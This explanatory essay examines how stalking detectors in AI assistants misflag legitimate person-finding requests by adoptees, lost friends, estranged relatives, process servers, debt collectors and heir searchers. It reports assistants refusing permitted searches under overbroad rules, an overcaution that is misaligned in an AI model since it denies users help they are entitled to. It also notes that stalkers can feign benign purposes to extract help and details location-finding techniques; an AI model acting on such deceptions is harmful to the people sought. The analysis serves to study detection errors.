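# False positives of stalking detectors on legitimate person-finding requests

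## What is a stalking detector, and when is its alarm false?

People use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude to look for old friends, birth parents, debtors and heirs. A person-finding request is any request for help identifying, locating or contacting a particular person. Most people who make these requests have ordinary reasons, but some are stalkers, and the companies that run the assistants try to stop them. A stalking detector is any mechanism that treats a conversation as likely stalking, whether separate software or the assistant's own judgement. A false positive is a legitimate conversation that the detector treats as stalking.

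A user might give a woman's full name and the town where she lived in the 1990s, and ask what became of her. She seems to have married, so the user asks for her married name, and then where she lives now. A school friend planning a reunion or a man she moved away to escape could have sent exactly the same messages. The two differ in their past with her and in what they will do with the address, neither of which appears in the text.

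### Stalking is a pattern, and a detector has only text

Stalking is repeated, unwanted pursuit or surveillance of a person that causes fear or serious distress. Legal definitions vary, but most require a "course of conduct" rather than a single act. *What is stalking?*, from SPARC, an American resource centre on stalking, sets the minimum at two incidents. Under the New York law reproduced in the State Senate's *Stalking in the fourth degree*, the offender must act intentionally and "for no legitimate purpose", direct a course of conduct at a specific person, and know, or have reason to know, that it is likely to cause reasonable fear or that it causes real harm. For some kinds of harm, someone must also have clearly told the offender to stop.

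The leading New York case, *People v. Stuart* (2003), shows why the word "course" matters. Judge Rosenblatt, writing for the state's highest court, described a man who gave flowers to a student he did not know on Valentine's Day 2000. He later brought her chocolates and a portrait he had drawn, then followed her almost every day for five weeks, to her gym, her lunch counter and her home. Several of these acts were innocent on their face. The New York Appellate Term (2002), which upheld his conviction at an earlier stage, recorded his explanation that he was handing out flyers for his employer and kept running into her by accident. The trial court did not believe him, having heard from the woman and an eyewitness and being able to consider the number of encounters.

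A detector has only the requester's side of the story, often before any contact has taken place. One search for an address is not a course of conduct, though repeated searches may be part of one, since definitions such as Fordham University's campus policy *Stalking* include monitoring and observing a person, even through third parties. But in most person-finding conversations, any conduct that would make the requester a stalker has already happened or has yet to happen, so the detector has to infer the requester's purpose from the wording.

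Courts also infer purpose from words. In a decision from New York Courts (2009), the judges concluded from the nature, content and volume of a defendant's unwanted e-mails that he had no legitimate purpose in sending them. The e-mails went to the victim herself, and nobody disputed that he had sent them. Questions to an assistant about a third person are much weaker evidence of purpose.

An explanation from the requester is some evidence of a legitimate purpose, but it doesn't settle much either, because a liar can easily give one. *Useless but Safe?* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether assistants become more useful once a user clarifies an innocent intent, has a language model play a user who gives a natural and credible account of a legitimate purpose. A stalker can write the same account. McGlynn, McDermott and colleagues interviewed Emma Pickering of the domestic abuse charity Refuge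 for *Invisible No More* (2026), a British report on chatbots and violence against women. She told them that a chatbot that refuses a direct request for stalking advice may still give the substance of that advice to someone who claims to be a victim in need of a safety plan.

### Where detection happens, and what it can set off

Often the assistant itself does the detecting. While writing a reply, it can ask why the user wants to know, add a warning, help with part of the task, or refuse. A separate classifier is a program that scores the conversation without taking part in it, usually to flag it. In account review, people later look at what the software has flagged.

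OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes such a chain for violence and other harm in general, with no separate procedure for stalking. Classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists flag conversations, and trained staff then read the flagged material in context, along with any pattern of behaviour over time. The staff can dismiss the flag, escalate it, or find a violation, in which case the company may close the account and any others the same person holds. Users can appeal. If a conversation indicates an imminent and credible risk to others, the company notifies the police. One reason OpenAI gives for human review is that automated systems may pick up signals without fully capturing intent. This describes the false-positive problem fairly, but the document doesn't report how many flags reviewers dismiss. Reviewers have more text than the classifier had, but they have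 only text and cannot question the person sought.

So a false positive can lead to anything from a one-sentence warning to a visit from the police. An error rate is hard to interpret without knowing which response the detector triggers.

Some refusals don't come from a detector. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) instructs the assistant not to answer requests for private or sensitive information about people, even if the information is somewhere online. In one example, a user asks for a mayor's personal mobile number. The assistant declines, offers the office number instead, and says it can help with official channels if the user states a purpose. The purpose affects which channel the assistant suggests, but the assistant still withholds the private number. In another example, the assistant correctly extracts names, class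 years and phone numbers from an alumni directory that the user has uploaded. Neither answer depends on whether the user seems dangerous. Sherman (2026), in *Dear Chatbots*, asked four assistants for "someone's home address" without naming anyone. All four at first declined, although they had no suspicious person to detect.

A wrongful refusal, meaning the refusal of a legitimate request, can therefore come from a false positive or from an overbroad rule. A better detector can prevent only the first kind. If a fixed rule makes the assistant refuse a user who is looking for a school friend, improving the detector won't help that user.

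### Why detectors score whole conversations

Asking for someone's married name is innocent on its own, and so is asking which gym is nearest to a given street. When the two questions come in the right order, with a few others in between, they start to look like preparation for an ambush. OpenAI similarly says of violence that a message which seems harmless alone can be part of a worrying pattern within a long conversation or across several.

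The technical literature on this is mostly about jailbreaks, in which a user manipulates an assistant into producing forbidden material, often over many turns. The same set-up applies to stalking detectors. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) treats a conversation C as a sequence of turns and has the detector estimate p(C), the probability that the whole conversation is harmful. The detector flags the conversation if p(C) reaches a threshold τ. A detector can also rescore the conversation after each turn, so it can intervene before the end. Lowering τ makes the detector flag more harmful conversations, but also more innocent ones.

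Scoring the sequence helps against a patient stalker, but it can also count against an honest searcher. The lowest level on the rating scale in *TRACE* (2026), a method for judging adversarial conversations by their whole course, is for conversations that stay consistent with an ordinary request "without any strategic narrowing toward harmful content". But anyone looking for a person narrows the search, going from a name to a town, then to a marriage record, and then to a street. Such a search can still fit the next level up, which covers sensitive conversations that remain credibly benign. The level after that covers a harmful direction that has not yet crossed the line. The school friend belongs in the credibly benign level and the stalker in the harmful one, even when their words are the same.

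The outward features most likely to set off an alarm are these:

- **A named private person.** The target is an individual with no public role, so public interest offers no easy excuse for the search.
- **Contact lost or broken off.** "We lost touch" may be the plain truth, or it may be how a requester describes someone who blocked him.
- **Requests for home, workplace, relatives or routine.** These are the places and people through which one can reach someone who does not answer.
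- **A wish that the person not be told.** This goes with surveillance. It also goes with surprise parties, and with people who are afraid of the person they are looking for.

The list is an inference from law and known misuse, not from knowledge of how any company's detector works. The inference is reasonable, because both sources describe these features. New York's statute specifically covers contact with a victim's family and acquaintances and appearances at the victim's workplace. McGlynn and colleagues describe tests in which a chatbot gathered a target's likely locations, the places she visited and when, and details of her friendships. A detector that ignored such requests would be a poor one. Legitimate conversations that share these features are hard benign cases, meaning that they look harmful from outside, and they are common in person-finding.

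### Counting the errors

Every conversation that a detector examines ends up in one of four boxes.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| **Stalking** | True positive: a stalker caught | False negative: a stalker missed |
| **Legitimate** | False positive: an innocent requester under suspicion | True negative: an innocent requester left alone |

Sensitivity is the share of real stalking conversations that the detector flags (top row only). The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate conversations that it flags (bottom row). Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really were stalking (first column).

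In a hypothetical set of 200 conversations, 20 involve stalking. A detector flags 18 of those 20, along with 18 of the 180 legitimate conversations. Its sensitivity is 90% and its false-positive rate is 10%, but its precision is 50%, meaning that half of the conversations it flags are legitimate. If stalking were rarer, precision would be even lower at the same sensitivity and false-positive rate.

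This literature has no published false-positive rate for person-finding requests. The nearest figures come from detectors for other kinds of harm. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tuned several conversation-level detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases in a calibration set, then ran them on about 1,000 ordinary multi-turn chats. Two detectors flagged none of the chats. A third flagged 11.6%, and 20% after the researchers recalibrated it on a paraphrased version of the calibration set. The chats were the same both times, so the increase came from the change in threshold. If a vendor quotes a single false-positive rate, it applies only to the threshold the vendor used.

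Even these figures probably overstate how well the detectors would do on person-finding requests. The researchers had filtered the ordinary chats to remove known unsafe keywords, which made the set easier than real traffic. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) reports that artificial benign conversations overstate a detector's performance. Its own artificial set consisted of 183 conversations that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written on subjects such as cooking, travel and hobbies. A detector that raises no alarm on those subjects may still raise one when someone is looking for a half-sister.

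### Who decides which conversations were stalking?

All of these measures assume that somebody knows the right answer for each conversation, but jailbreak datasets don't agree on how to decide it. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* notes that some datasets count a conversation as positive if the user showed malicious intent at any point, and others only if the assistant produced forbidden content. If these rules were applied to stalking, a conversation in which the assistant turned a stalker away would be positive only under the first, so the same detector would get two different scores.

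The most faithful label would be based on whether the requester went on to frighten anyone, but an AI company rarely finds out. The labels are likely to come from annotators who read the same text as the detector and have the same trouble interpreting it. If they find it creepy to ask for a married name and then an address, they will label an old school friend a stalker, and the detector's false alarm will be counted as correct. If they believe a stalker's plausible lie, a correct alarm will be counted as false. Such a study measures how often the detector agrees with annotators, which is useful to know but isn't the same as its accuracy.

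Invented conversations avoid the difficulty because the scenario's writer decides what is true. *Useless but Safe?* uses this method, giving its simulated user a "true benign scenario" to draw on. But invented conversations are less realistic than real ones, and evidence on artificial benign data suggests that the gap can be large.

### Legitimate and welcome are different things

Better labels would not resolve the cases where a search is lawful and well meant but the person sought does not want to be found. A debtor seldom wants to hear from a creditor, and a woman who gave up a baby forty years ago may dread a letter from her grown child, even though the child has good reason to write.

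The law partly separates whether contact is unwelcome from whether it has a legitimate purpose. Rosenblatt read "no legitimate purpose" as the absence of any reason to engage someone "other than to hound, frighten, intimidate or threaten". The Appellate Term had already said that the statute wasn't intended to cover the private detective or the "repo man", who takes back goods from people behind on their payments, even though hardly anyone welcomes either.

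Good intentions don't rule out stalking either. Rosenblatt stressed that the New York statute looks at "what the offenders do, not what they mean by it", so it reaches stalkers who sincerely believe that their victims love them. By contrast, the federal statute, reproduced in govinfo's *Stalking*, covers placing someone under surveillance with intent to kill, injure, harass or intimidate. The New York approach is more useful for judging a detector, because a requester's sincerity is very hard to establish from a transcript.

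A false positive is a mistake about the requester's purpose and conduct. If a grown daughter is looking for her birth mother to write her one letter, an alarm is false, even if the letter turns out to be unwelcome. If the mother replies that she wants no contact and the daughter keeps turning up at the mother's workplace, an alarm may well be right. The mother's interest in not being found is a separate consideration, and it can be a good reason to withhold her address even when nobody suspects the daughter of anything.

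## Why do searches for lost friends and birth relatives look like stalking?

People looking for a birth mother or an old friend have to do much of what a stalker does. They also have to search without the other person's knowledge, because they can't ask permission until they find that person. Adoptees' searches are the clearest example, and several governments publish figures on who searches and what answer they get.

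### An adoptee's search, step by step

The early steps of a search look harmless even to a suspicious reader. *Adoption Search in Washington State*, a leaflet from the state's child welfare department (DCYF), starts with emotional preparation and collecting what the adoptee already knows, then moves on to state law, a reunion registry, missing documents and court filings. An assistant could help with all of this before the adoptee has named anyone. The search starts to resemble stalking later, as in the example of an invented adoptee born in Oregon in 1968.

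She begins by ordering her original birth certificate, which Oregon keeps in a sealed file but has issued to adult adoptees since 2000, according to the State of Oregon's *Measure 58 History*. In another state she might have to ask the adoption agency for its file, and state law determines what an agency may give her, according to the National Council for Adoption. The certificate names her mother. She tells the assistant that her mother was Carol Whitlock, aged 19, of Eugene, and asks what became of her. The user has now named a private person with whom she has had no contact for over fifty years.

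Carol Whitlock may have married twice since then, and the certificate may not name the father, so the adoptee takes a DNA test. The testing company compares her DNA with that of its other customers and lists those who share some of it, and how much. First cousins share about an eighth of their DNA on average, as do a half-uncle and his niece, so a match narrows down the relationship without settling it. Her closest match uses only his initials. When she asks the assistant how to work out who "R.W." is, she is asking it to identify a stranger who chose not to give his name.

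To work out how R.W. is related to her, the adoptee builds a family tree. If he is her first cousin, they share a pair of grandparents, and one of those grandparents' children is her mother or father. Obituaries often list the surviving children with their married names and home towns. She pastes in the grandfather's obituary and asks for every child and grandchild, with surname and town, checked against marriage records. She wants the list as evidence of who her mother is, but a stalker would want the same list to reach a woman through her family.

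The obituary names three daughters, one of whom was 19 in 1968. The adoptee now asks where this woman lives, whether a certain Facebook profile is hers, and whether she has a husband and other children. The adoptee may look at the profile for weeks before daring to write. Black, Moyer and Goldberg studied 77 adoptive parents, some of whom looked up birth relatives online out of curiosity and to share what they found with their children, without having to engage with the relatives. Adoptees may behave differently, but to an outside observer, anyone who does this is watching a person who doesn't know it.

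Finally she asks for help with a letter that the mother's husband won't understand if he opens it. This is concealment, but it protects the mother, who may never have told her family about the baby. Searchers hide things from their own families too. March (1990), in *The Stranger Who Bore Me*, interviewed sixty adoptees who had met their birth mothers and found that many had kept the search and the reunion from their adoptive parents. So a searcher who wants secrecy may not be trying to hide anything from the person she is looking for.

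The tone of such a conversation can also make the adoptee look like a stalker. Kay and Taverner (2022), in *Adoptees' views and experiences of direct-to-consumer (DTC) genomic testing*, interviewed ten British adoptees, who spoke of "gnawing curiosity", of desperation that overrode caution, and of using DNA results to "build a case". The interviews show that strong feeling occurs in legitimate searches, though so few volunteers, recruited through social media, can't show how common it is. A detector that treats intensity as a sign of fixation would misclassify some of these searches.

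The question about the birth mother's address is probably the most likely to set off a detector, because by then the conversation also contains her name, her relatives and perhaps a plan for secrecy.

### Donor-conceived people and birth parents

Many people conceived with donated sperm or eggs have to start with a DNA test because no certificate names the donor. In Britain, those conceived since April 2005 can learn the donor's identity at 18, but those conceived earlier were given no such right. Zadeh, Jones and Jadva (2024), in *'I have to remind myself that everyone's search is different'*, surveyed 88 donor-conceived adults in the UK. Of these, 39 were actively searching for the donor or for half-siblings from the same donor, 44 were open to contact and 5 were not searching. The active searchers used DNA tests and social media more than the others did. Fifty-nine respondents had found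 a genetic relative or been found by one, including three of the five who weren't searching. Most respondents belonged to organisations for donor-conceived people, so searchers are probably overrepresented. Some donors have many offspring, and a user tracing these half-siblings will ask about one stranger after another.

Birth parents have fewer official ways to search. The State of Oregon's *Access to records* explains that they cannot get their child's birth record there without a court order. A mother looking for her grown son may know his date and place of birth but not the name his adoptive parents gave him. She then has to ask for men who fit a description, and her son may not know that he is adopted.

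An alarm is much easier to justify if the child is still a minor. *The Search for Origin of Young Adoptees* (Skandrani, Moro and Harf, 2021), a study of five adoptive families who sought counselling, describes adolescents whose birth parents contacted them directly, though the adolescents had not searched for them. HuffPost UK's *When Adoption And Social Media Collide* reports that some adoptive parents are advised to post nothing for several years so that birth relatives can't find the child. Beth Neil, a social work researcher quoted in the article, suggests that most adopted people who make contact through social media do so out of frustration at having no other way. The same may well be true of birth parents, but it doesn't entitle them to know where a twelve-year-old is.

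### A lost friend with a new surname

A man is looking for Susan Doyle, who shared a house with him at university in 1994. He has her maiden name, her home town and perhaps her brother's name, but no certificate, agency file or DNA match. He asks whether she married. The assistant suggests looking for a wedding notice or a parent's obituary, and the obituary names her as Susan Keller, of another town. He asks which of several Susan Kellers she is, and gives her degree subject to narrow the list by profession. Then he asks where she works, since a work e-mail address is often the easiest way to reach someone.

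Within four or five messages, a man looking for an old friend has named a private person, admitted that they lost contact, used her relatives to find her and asked where she works. Her new surname is hard to interpret because she may have taken it when she married or changed it to avoid being found. The man himself may not know which.

An adoptee can mention a certificate or a file number, though this proves little in a chat. Someone searching for an old friend usually has only his own account of the friendship. He also has no equivalent of the official registers or tracing services that some countries run for adoptees.

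### How many people search?

Oregon had received 13,455 orders for original birth certificates by 31 May 2023. Adoptees had been unable to get these records for decades, and 5,832 of the orders came in the first year they could. By 2022–23, orders had fallen to 111 a year. The Australian Institute of Health and Welfare's *Adoptions* reports 1,666 applications for adoption information in 2024–25, excluding Victoria. Of these, 1,410 were for identifying information, and adoptees made 980 of them. Applications have risen in at least one state, Western Australia, from 210 in 2022–23 to 305 in 2024–25, according to the state government's *Adoption data*.

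Ireland separates requests for records from requests to trace a person, and the tracing requests are closer to what people ask of an assistant. The Adoption Authority of Ireland's *Annual Report 2024* lists 1,264 applications for records and 403 referrals for tracing. Of those referrals, 317 were from parents and children looking for each other, 61 concerned siblings, 23 concerned other relatives, and 2 had priority for health or other exceptional reasons. Almost all searches between parent and child start with the child. In 2023, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 318 of 410 referrals came from adoptees seeking a birth parent and only two from birth parents seeking a child. In the 201 tracing cases the Authority closed in 2024, the average applicant was 54 and the average person sought was 71.

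These figures are a poor guide to the requests assistants see. Some people who order a birth certificate never look for anyone, and official counts leave out everyone who searches privately through DNA tests and social media. *Direct-to-consumer genetic testing*, a study of prospective users' attitudes, puts the number of people who have taken such tests in the tens of millions, but most are probably curious about ancestry rather than looking for a parent. Searches for lost friends are not officially recorded. They may far outnumber all adoption searches, since nearly everyone has lost touch with somebody, but this is a guess.

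### How do birth parents respond?

In 1998, Oregon voters passed a ballot measure giving adult adoptees access to their original birth certificates. The next year, the legislature added a form on which birth parents can state whether they want contact. By 31 May 2023, the state had issued 12,948 certificates and received 709 forms. Birth parents asked for direct contact on 583 of the forms (82%), contact through an intermediary on 37 (5%), and no contact on 89 (13%).

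Bastard Nation's *Oregon Measure 58*, a post by a group that campaigns for adoptees' access to their records, divides the number of no-contact forms by the number of certificates issued and gets 0.69%. The group takes this as proof that no mothers fear their adult children. The division is correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because it assumes that every parent who filed nothing is willing to be contacted. At least 12,239 of the certificates, about 95%, have no matching form. The parents who filed nothing include some who have died, some who never heard of the form, some who would welcome a letter and some who are afraid to write to a state office about the matter.

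The 13% isn't a reliable refusal rate either, because parents chose whether to file. Those who wanted no contact had to supply an updated medical history, which may have discouraged some from filing. Of the 89 refusals, 79 arrived in the first year, perhaps because the long court case had made the law well known.

Irish tracing outcomes are better, though incomplete, evidence of whether birth parents want contact, because a social worker approaches the parent, who can agree, refuse or not respond. The Adoption Authority of Ireland closed 103 searches for birth mothers and 56 for birth fathers in 2024.

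| Outcome of the search | Birth mothers | Birth fathers |
|---|---|---|
| Reunion | 13 | 6 |
| Contact refused | 16 | 4 |
| No response | 20 | 3 |
| Intermediary's work ended before a reunion | 7 | 2 |
| Parent had died | 14 | 6 |
| Too little information, or parent not located | 3 | 17 |
| Search withdrawn or never activated | 29 | 17 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **103** | **56** |

The first four rows cover 56 mothers who seem to have been alive and reachable. Of these, 13 (23%) had a reunion, 16 (29%) refused contact and 20 (36%) did not respond. The reunion rate for fathers was somewhat higher, at 6 out of 15, but the numbers are too small to be reliable. The larger difference is that so many searches for fathers failed for lack of information, which is one reason adoptees turn to DNA testing.

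Oregon's figures suggest much more openness to contact than Ireland's, mainly because they describe different people. The Oregon parents came forward on their own, often years before anyone approached them, while the Irish mothers were mostly elderly and were answering a request. The Authority's research on Irish adoption since 1952 found a persistent culture of secrecy. The Irish figures also leave out adoptees who found a parent without help, and those parents may have been easier to find or more willing. Neither set measures what happens when a stranger's message arrives with no social worker in between, which is the likely outcome of a search with an assistant.

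Siblings appear to be more receptive. In the same Irish figures, 7 of the 11 searches for an adopted sibling ended in a reunion.

### People who do not want to be found

When Oregon's measure passed, a group of birth mothers sued, arguing that they had received promises of confidentiality that nobody could lawfully withdraw. They lost at every stage, but the litigation delayed the law until May 2000. A woman whose husband of thirty years doesn't know about her first child has a lot to lose from even a kind letter. Bastard Nation repeats, in order to mock it, a lawyer's story about a mother who for years would not answer her door or telephone for fear that her child would turn up. The story is second-hand, but such a mother would be unlikely to file a form.

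Adoptees also sometimes refuse contact. The Parliament of Australia's *Adoption* reports that one state had 4,215 contact vetoes, which formally record that a person does not want to be approached, in force in June 2009. Adoptees had lodged 2,359 of them and birth mothers 1,803. In the first month of Ireland's contact register in 2022, 820 of 891 applicants wanted some level of contact and 32 wanted none, according to the Adoption Authority of Ireland's *Almost 900 adopted persons and birth parents register contact preferences*. Adoptees made up 24 of those 32, but they also made up most of the applicants, so this doesn't show that they refuse more often than parents do. Still, a birth parent who assumes that the child is waiting to hear from them may be wrong.

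Vetoes mostly concern older adoptions. AIHW counts 7,711 in force in June 2025, but only one was added in the preceding year. The Parliament of Australia describes a state where they apply only to adoptions before October 1990.

The law has dealt with this conflict by regulating information and contact separately. In that state, an adoptee can still learn the identity of a parent who has a veto, but must first sign an undertaking not to use the information to seek contact. Attempting contact is an offence. According to the Australian Bureau of Statistics, another Australian law, the Adoption Act 1993, lets adoptees have information that identifies a birth parent, but not the parent's home address. In Ireland, if a parent has asked for no contact, the applicant must discuss that wish in a conversation before receiving the records. Ten such conversations took place in 2024, and no applicant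 refused one. An assistant can't tell whether a veto exists unless the requester mentions it, and an unsupervised DNA search can bypass all these arrangements.

### Estranged relatives

Searches for estranged relatives are harder to judge than searches for birth relatives. A birth mother has usually never rejected her grown child as a person, since the two have not met since the child was an infant. An estranged daughter knows her father, and if she changed her number and moved without leaving an address, she has in effect already refused contact with him. His request for her new address is an attempt to get around that refusal.

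Being estranged from a relative doesn't make someone a stalker. Relatives also lose contact through divorce, addiction, a quarrel over a will or one parent's campaign against the other, and people regret it. Brothers and sisters who grew up in different foster homes may have had no say in the separation. A father who writes that his daughter "cut me off six years ago, and I only want to know that she's alive" may be telling the whole truth. But some children leave because a parent beat or sexually abused them, and such a parent could write the same sentence. He may even believe it, since abusers don't always describe what they did as abuse.

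The figures in the adoption registers don't help here because they cover people separated by adoption rather than people who left. An alarm on an estranged parent's request may therefore be correct more often than one on an adoptee's, though nobody has measured either. The requester's account of who ended the contact matters a good deal. "We lost touch when she moved to Canada" and "she blocked me everywhere" both describe lost contact, but the second indicates that the other person chose to end it.

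### A first approach and what comes after it

A legitimate searcher normally approaches the other person once. She writes privately, says who she is and what she hopes for, and leaves the other person free to say no or ignore the letter. An intermediary or a contact register can make the approach gentler. It may still cause distress, but it normally isn't stalking. The exception is when the other person has already refused contact, through a veto or by telling the searcher to stay away, because then even the first letter goes against a known wish.

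Persistence begins when the searcher knows the other person has refused contact and carries on anyway, for example by writing from a new account or waiting outside the house. This is much stronger evidence of stalking than anything in the search itself. Most refused searchers probably stop. Clients who gave feedback to the Adoption Authority of Ireland generally described tracing as a positive experience even when they did not get the outcome they had hoped for, but people who give a tracing service feedback are not the ones most likely to pursue a parent against her will.

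Getting no reply falls between agreement and refusal. Twenty of the 103 Irish searches for birth mothers ended without a response, and a letter from someone searching on her own can go to the wrong house or reach the mother's husband instead. Sending a second letter some months later seems reasonable, but going to the mother's door doesn't, because it takes away her choice of whether to respond.

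A mother's refusal also doesn't settle whether the adoptee may contact the mother's other children. These half-siblings haven't refused contact and might be delighted to hear from her, but a message to one of them would reveal the secret their mother has just chosen to keep. If the adoptee asks an assistant for her half-brother's address the day after the refusal, she may be starting a new, legitimate search or putting pressure on her mother through the family, and she may not be sure which herself.

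## Why do courts, creditors, estates and journalists need to find people?

Some people search for others because their work requires it. Process servers, who deliver court papers, and debt collectors usually have no personal feelings about the people they look for. But they may ask an assistant for more than an adoptee would, such as what car a woman drives, when she is at home and who her relatives are. Many of these searchers are legally required to look, and some are also legally required to keep the reason confidential.

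### Serving court papers

A court can't fairly take away someone's money or home without telling that person about the case. The U.S. Supreme Court set the standard for such notice in *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950). A New York trust company had pooled the money of 113 small trusts, nearly three million dollars in all, and asked a court to approve its accounts. Approval would stop the beneficiaries from later suing the company over how it had managed the money. The company announced the hearing only in a local newspaper, in a notice that listed the trusts but not their beneficiaries.

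Justice Jackson, writing for the Court, held that notice must be "reasonably calculated, under all the circumstances" to reach the people concerned. The method must be one that someone who really wanted to inform the absent person might choose. The company had many beneficiaries' names and addresses on its books, so it had to write to them. For people it could not find with due diligence, the newspaper notice was enough, because nothing else was much more likely to work. Jackson also excused the company from searching for people whose interests were remote or merely possible, since the cost would have used up the benefit of pooling the trusts. So how hard one has to search depends partly on what the absent person could lose.

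In a later railroad case, the U.S. Supreme Court called notice by publication "a poor, and sometimes a hopeless, substitute" for actual service. The Court also applied the *Mullane* rule to Kentucky tenants, holding that the state had violated their rights by ordering their eviction without adequate notice. These cases show why a thorough search can protect the person sought, who may otherwise learn of the lawsuit only after losing it.

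Courts therefore expect a plaintiff to make a "diligent search" before resorting to a newspaper notice. The Florida Family Law Rules of Procedure's *Affidavit of Diligent Search and Inquiry* lists sources the searcher can try: motor vehicle, arrest and prison records, hospitals and utility companies near the last known address, and the armed forces. The *Instructions for Affidavit of Diligent Search and Inquiry* from Florida's 13th Judicial Circuit adds the post office and the last known employer, which the searcher should ask for any address where it sent tax forms or pension payments.

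The searcher then swears to the results on a form such as the *Affidavit of Diligent Search and Inquiry* (2024) from Florida's 15th Judicial Circuit. That circuit will not proceed with the case unless the searcher attaches the result of every search on its minimum list. Florida's 18th Judicial Circuit instructs searchers to follow up every lead and requires them to have the papers served in person if they find an address. When the missing person is a parent in a child-welfare case, the Florida Department of Children and Families' *Affidavit of Diligent Search Checklist for Compliance with FS 39.503* requires inquiries of all the parent's relatives known to the petitioner.

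Suppose a woman wants to divorce a husband who left years ago. She pastes the family court's checklist into an assistant and works through it, asking about his employer, his car registration, his electricity supplier and whether he is in hospital or prison. A detector could easily mistake this for obsession, but if she skips too many items, the judge may not let her case go ahead.

To deliver court papers to a defendant in person effectively, a server needs some idea of the person's routine as well as their address. The Sacramento County Public Law Library's *Personal Service*, a guide for people without lawyers, explains that the server must try at least three times before leaving the papers with another adult. The attempts must be on different days and at different times, cover all known addresses, and fall at hours when the person is likely to be there.

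Official forms ask for the same information. Californians who want a sheriff to deliver court papers must fill in the Judicial Council of California's *Request for Sheriff to Serve Court Papers* (2026). They give the person's home or business address, any gate code and the best time to serve there. If they can, they also describe the person, including tattoos, scars, vehicle and number plate, and they may attach a photograph. The form also asks about weapons, any history of violence and aggressive animals. State law requires the form to ask for a name, address and description, according to the Judicial Council of California (2023). The federal form on the website of the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2024) has a space for all telephone numbers and "Estimated Times Available for Service".

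A detector would probably flag the same details in a chat, though this is inferred and has not been measured. Asking what time a woman gets home and what she drives sounds very alarming, even without any mention of violence.

The user doesn't have to be a professional either. According to the Sacramento County Public Law Library, parties can't serve their own papers, but almost any other adult can, including a friend or relative. So a man who asks when someone is usually home may be the brother of that person's ex-wife, serving her papers to save her a fee. He has no licence to show and may well dislike the person he is looking for. A detector that accepted only professional servers would reject his request, even though the court would accept his service if he did it properly.

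### What debt collectors may ask, and what they must not say

Debtors often move, sometimes because of the debt. A collector who has lost track of a debtor usually starts with the details on the original application and then tries public records and commercial databases. If these fail, the collector may call a relative, a neighbour or a former employer.

American law restricts those calls. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act, as set out in the U.S. Code, generally bars collectors from discussing a debt with anyone but the debtor and a few others, such as the debtor's lawyer. It makes an exception for getting "location information", which means the debtor's home, home telephone number or workplace, the same details a stalker would want.

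Under the U.S. Code's *Acquisition of location information* (2024), a collector who asks a third party for them must follow these rules:

- Give their own name and say that they are confirming or correcting location information. They may name their employer only if the other person expressly asks.
- Not say that the person owes a debt.
- Contact each third party only once, unless that party asks for another call or the collector reasonably believes that the first answer was wrong or incomplete and that the party now knows the right one.
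- Not use postcards.
- Put nothing on an envelope or in a letter that reveals the business of debt collection.
- Deal only with the debtor's lawyer once they know there is one and can easily find the lawyer's details, unless the lawyer fails to reply within a reasonable time.

Rules that bar collectors from telling other people about a debt protect debtors from embarrassment in front of their families and employers, but they also make a lawful inquiry look evasive. A collector might ask an assistant to write to a woman's sister, requesting the woman's current address without giving the real reason. The request looks like an attempt to get around the woman's defences, but an assistant that insisted on telling the sister about the debt would be pushing the collector to break the law.

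The Act requires collectors to give their own name, so a collector can't pose as an old school friend. A request for a false identity is therefore inconsistent with lawful collection, although a request to keep the debt out of a letter is consistent with it. If a debtor asks in writing for contact to stop, the collector may then send only a few specified kinds of notice. The Act also forbids collectors to call repeatedly with intent to annoy. As in stalking law, much depends on how the searcher behaves after finding the person.

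Even specialists disagree about parts of the exception. One court held that a collector broke the law by asking a third party to have the debtor call back, because getting the debtor to call isn't the same as confirming where the debtor is. The commentary *Prohibition Regarding Leaving Messages When Seeking Location Information* advises collectors not to leave such messages. ACA International, the collectors' trade association, reports that another court allowed one. In court, the collector may have to prove that a contact was a permitted inquiry. *Communications with third parties*, by the law firm Severson & Werson, reports that a federal appeals court ruled this way in 2015.

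The Act mainly covers people who collect debts for others. Someone who collects her own debt in her own name generally falls outside it, as does a person serving court papers to enforce a debt. So this federal law wouldn't stop a woman who lent a former flatmate $3,000 from asking his mother for his address and saying why she wants it. If she sues and wins, she may also need to know where he works. In Los Angeles, a creditor who wants a court to question a debtor about his assets must tell the sheriff where the debtor usually lives or works, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *Civil Process Service*.

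Requests to find someone over a private loan are harder to classify than requests over a commercial debt. A man whose ex-girlfriend owes him money has a real reason to find her, but he may also be the person she moved to get away from. A bank's collector almost never has such a history with the debtor. Proof of the debt would be of little use to a detector, because the debt can be genuine in both cases.

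When a debtor dies, the debt collector has to look for whoever is handling the estate. *Acquisition of location information*, a regulation from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), lets the collector tell third parties that this is why they are calling. The collector may end up looking for the dead person's children, as an heir searcher does.

### From a death record to living relatives

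When someone dies without a will, the law usually passes the estate to relatives in a fixed order, starting with any spouse and children. If nobody knows of any relatives, a professional heir searcher may look for them. In England and Wales, the government publishes a list of unclaimed estates, and heir-hunting firms use it to find work.

Imagine that Leonard Pike, a retired electrician, dies at 84 in a rented flat, and the neighbours think he had no family. A searcher starts with his death record, which gives his date and place of birth. His birth record names his parents. Marriage and birth records show no wife or children, so the searcher looks for his parents' other children and finds two sisters. One died unmarried. The other married twice and had three children, with two different surnames among them. If they are the closest surviving relatives, they inherit, and the searcher needs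 their current addresses.

Like the adoptee described earlier, an heir searcher works from certificates to a family tree. But the adoptee wanted one particular woman, while the heir searcher has to find everyone with an equal claim and check that no one has a better one, so a request for all the nieces and nephews of a dead stranger is ordinary. In Florida's 13th Judicial Circuit, the probate version of the *Affidavit of Diligent Search and Inquiry* is similarly broad. It includes asking relatives, checking whether the missing person has died, and contacting trade unions and occupational licensing bodies.

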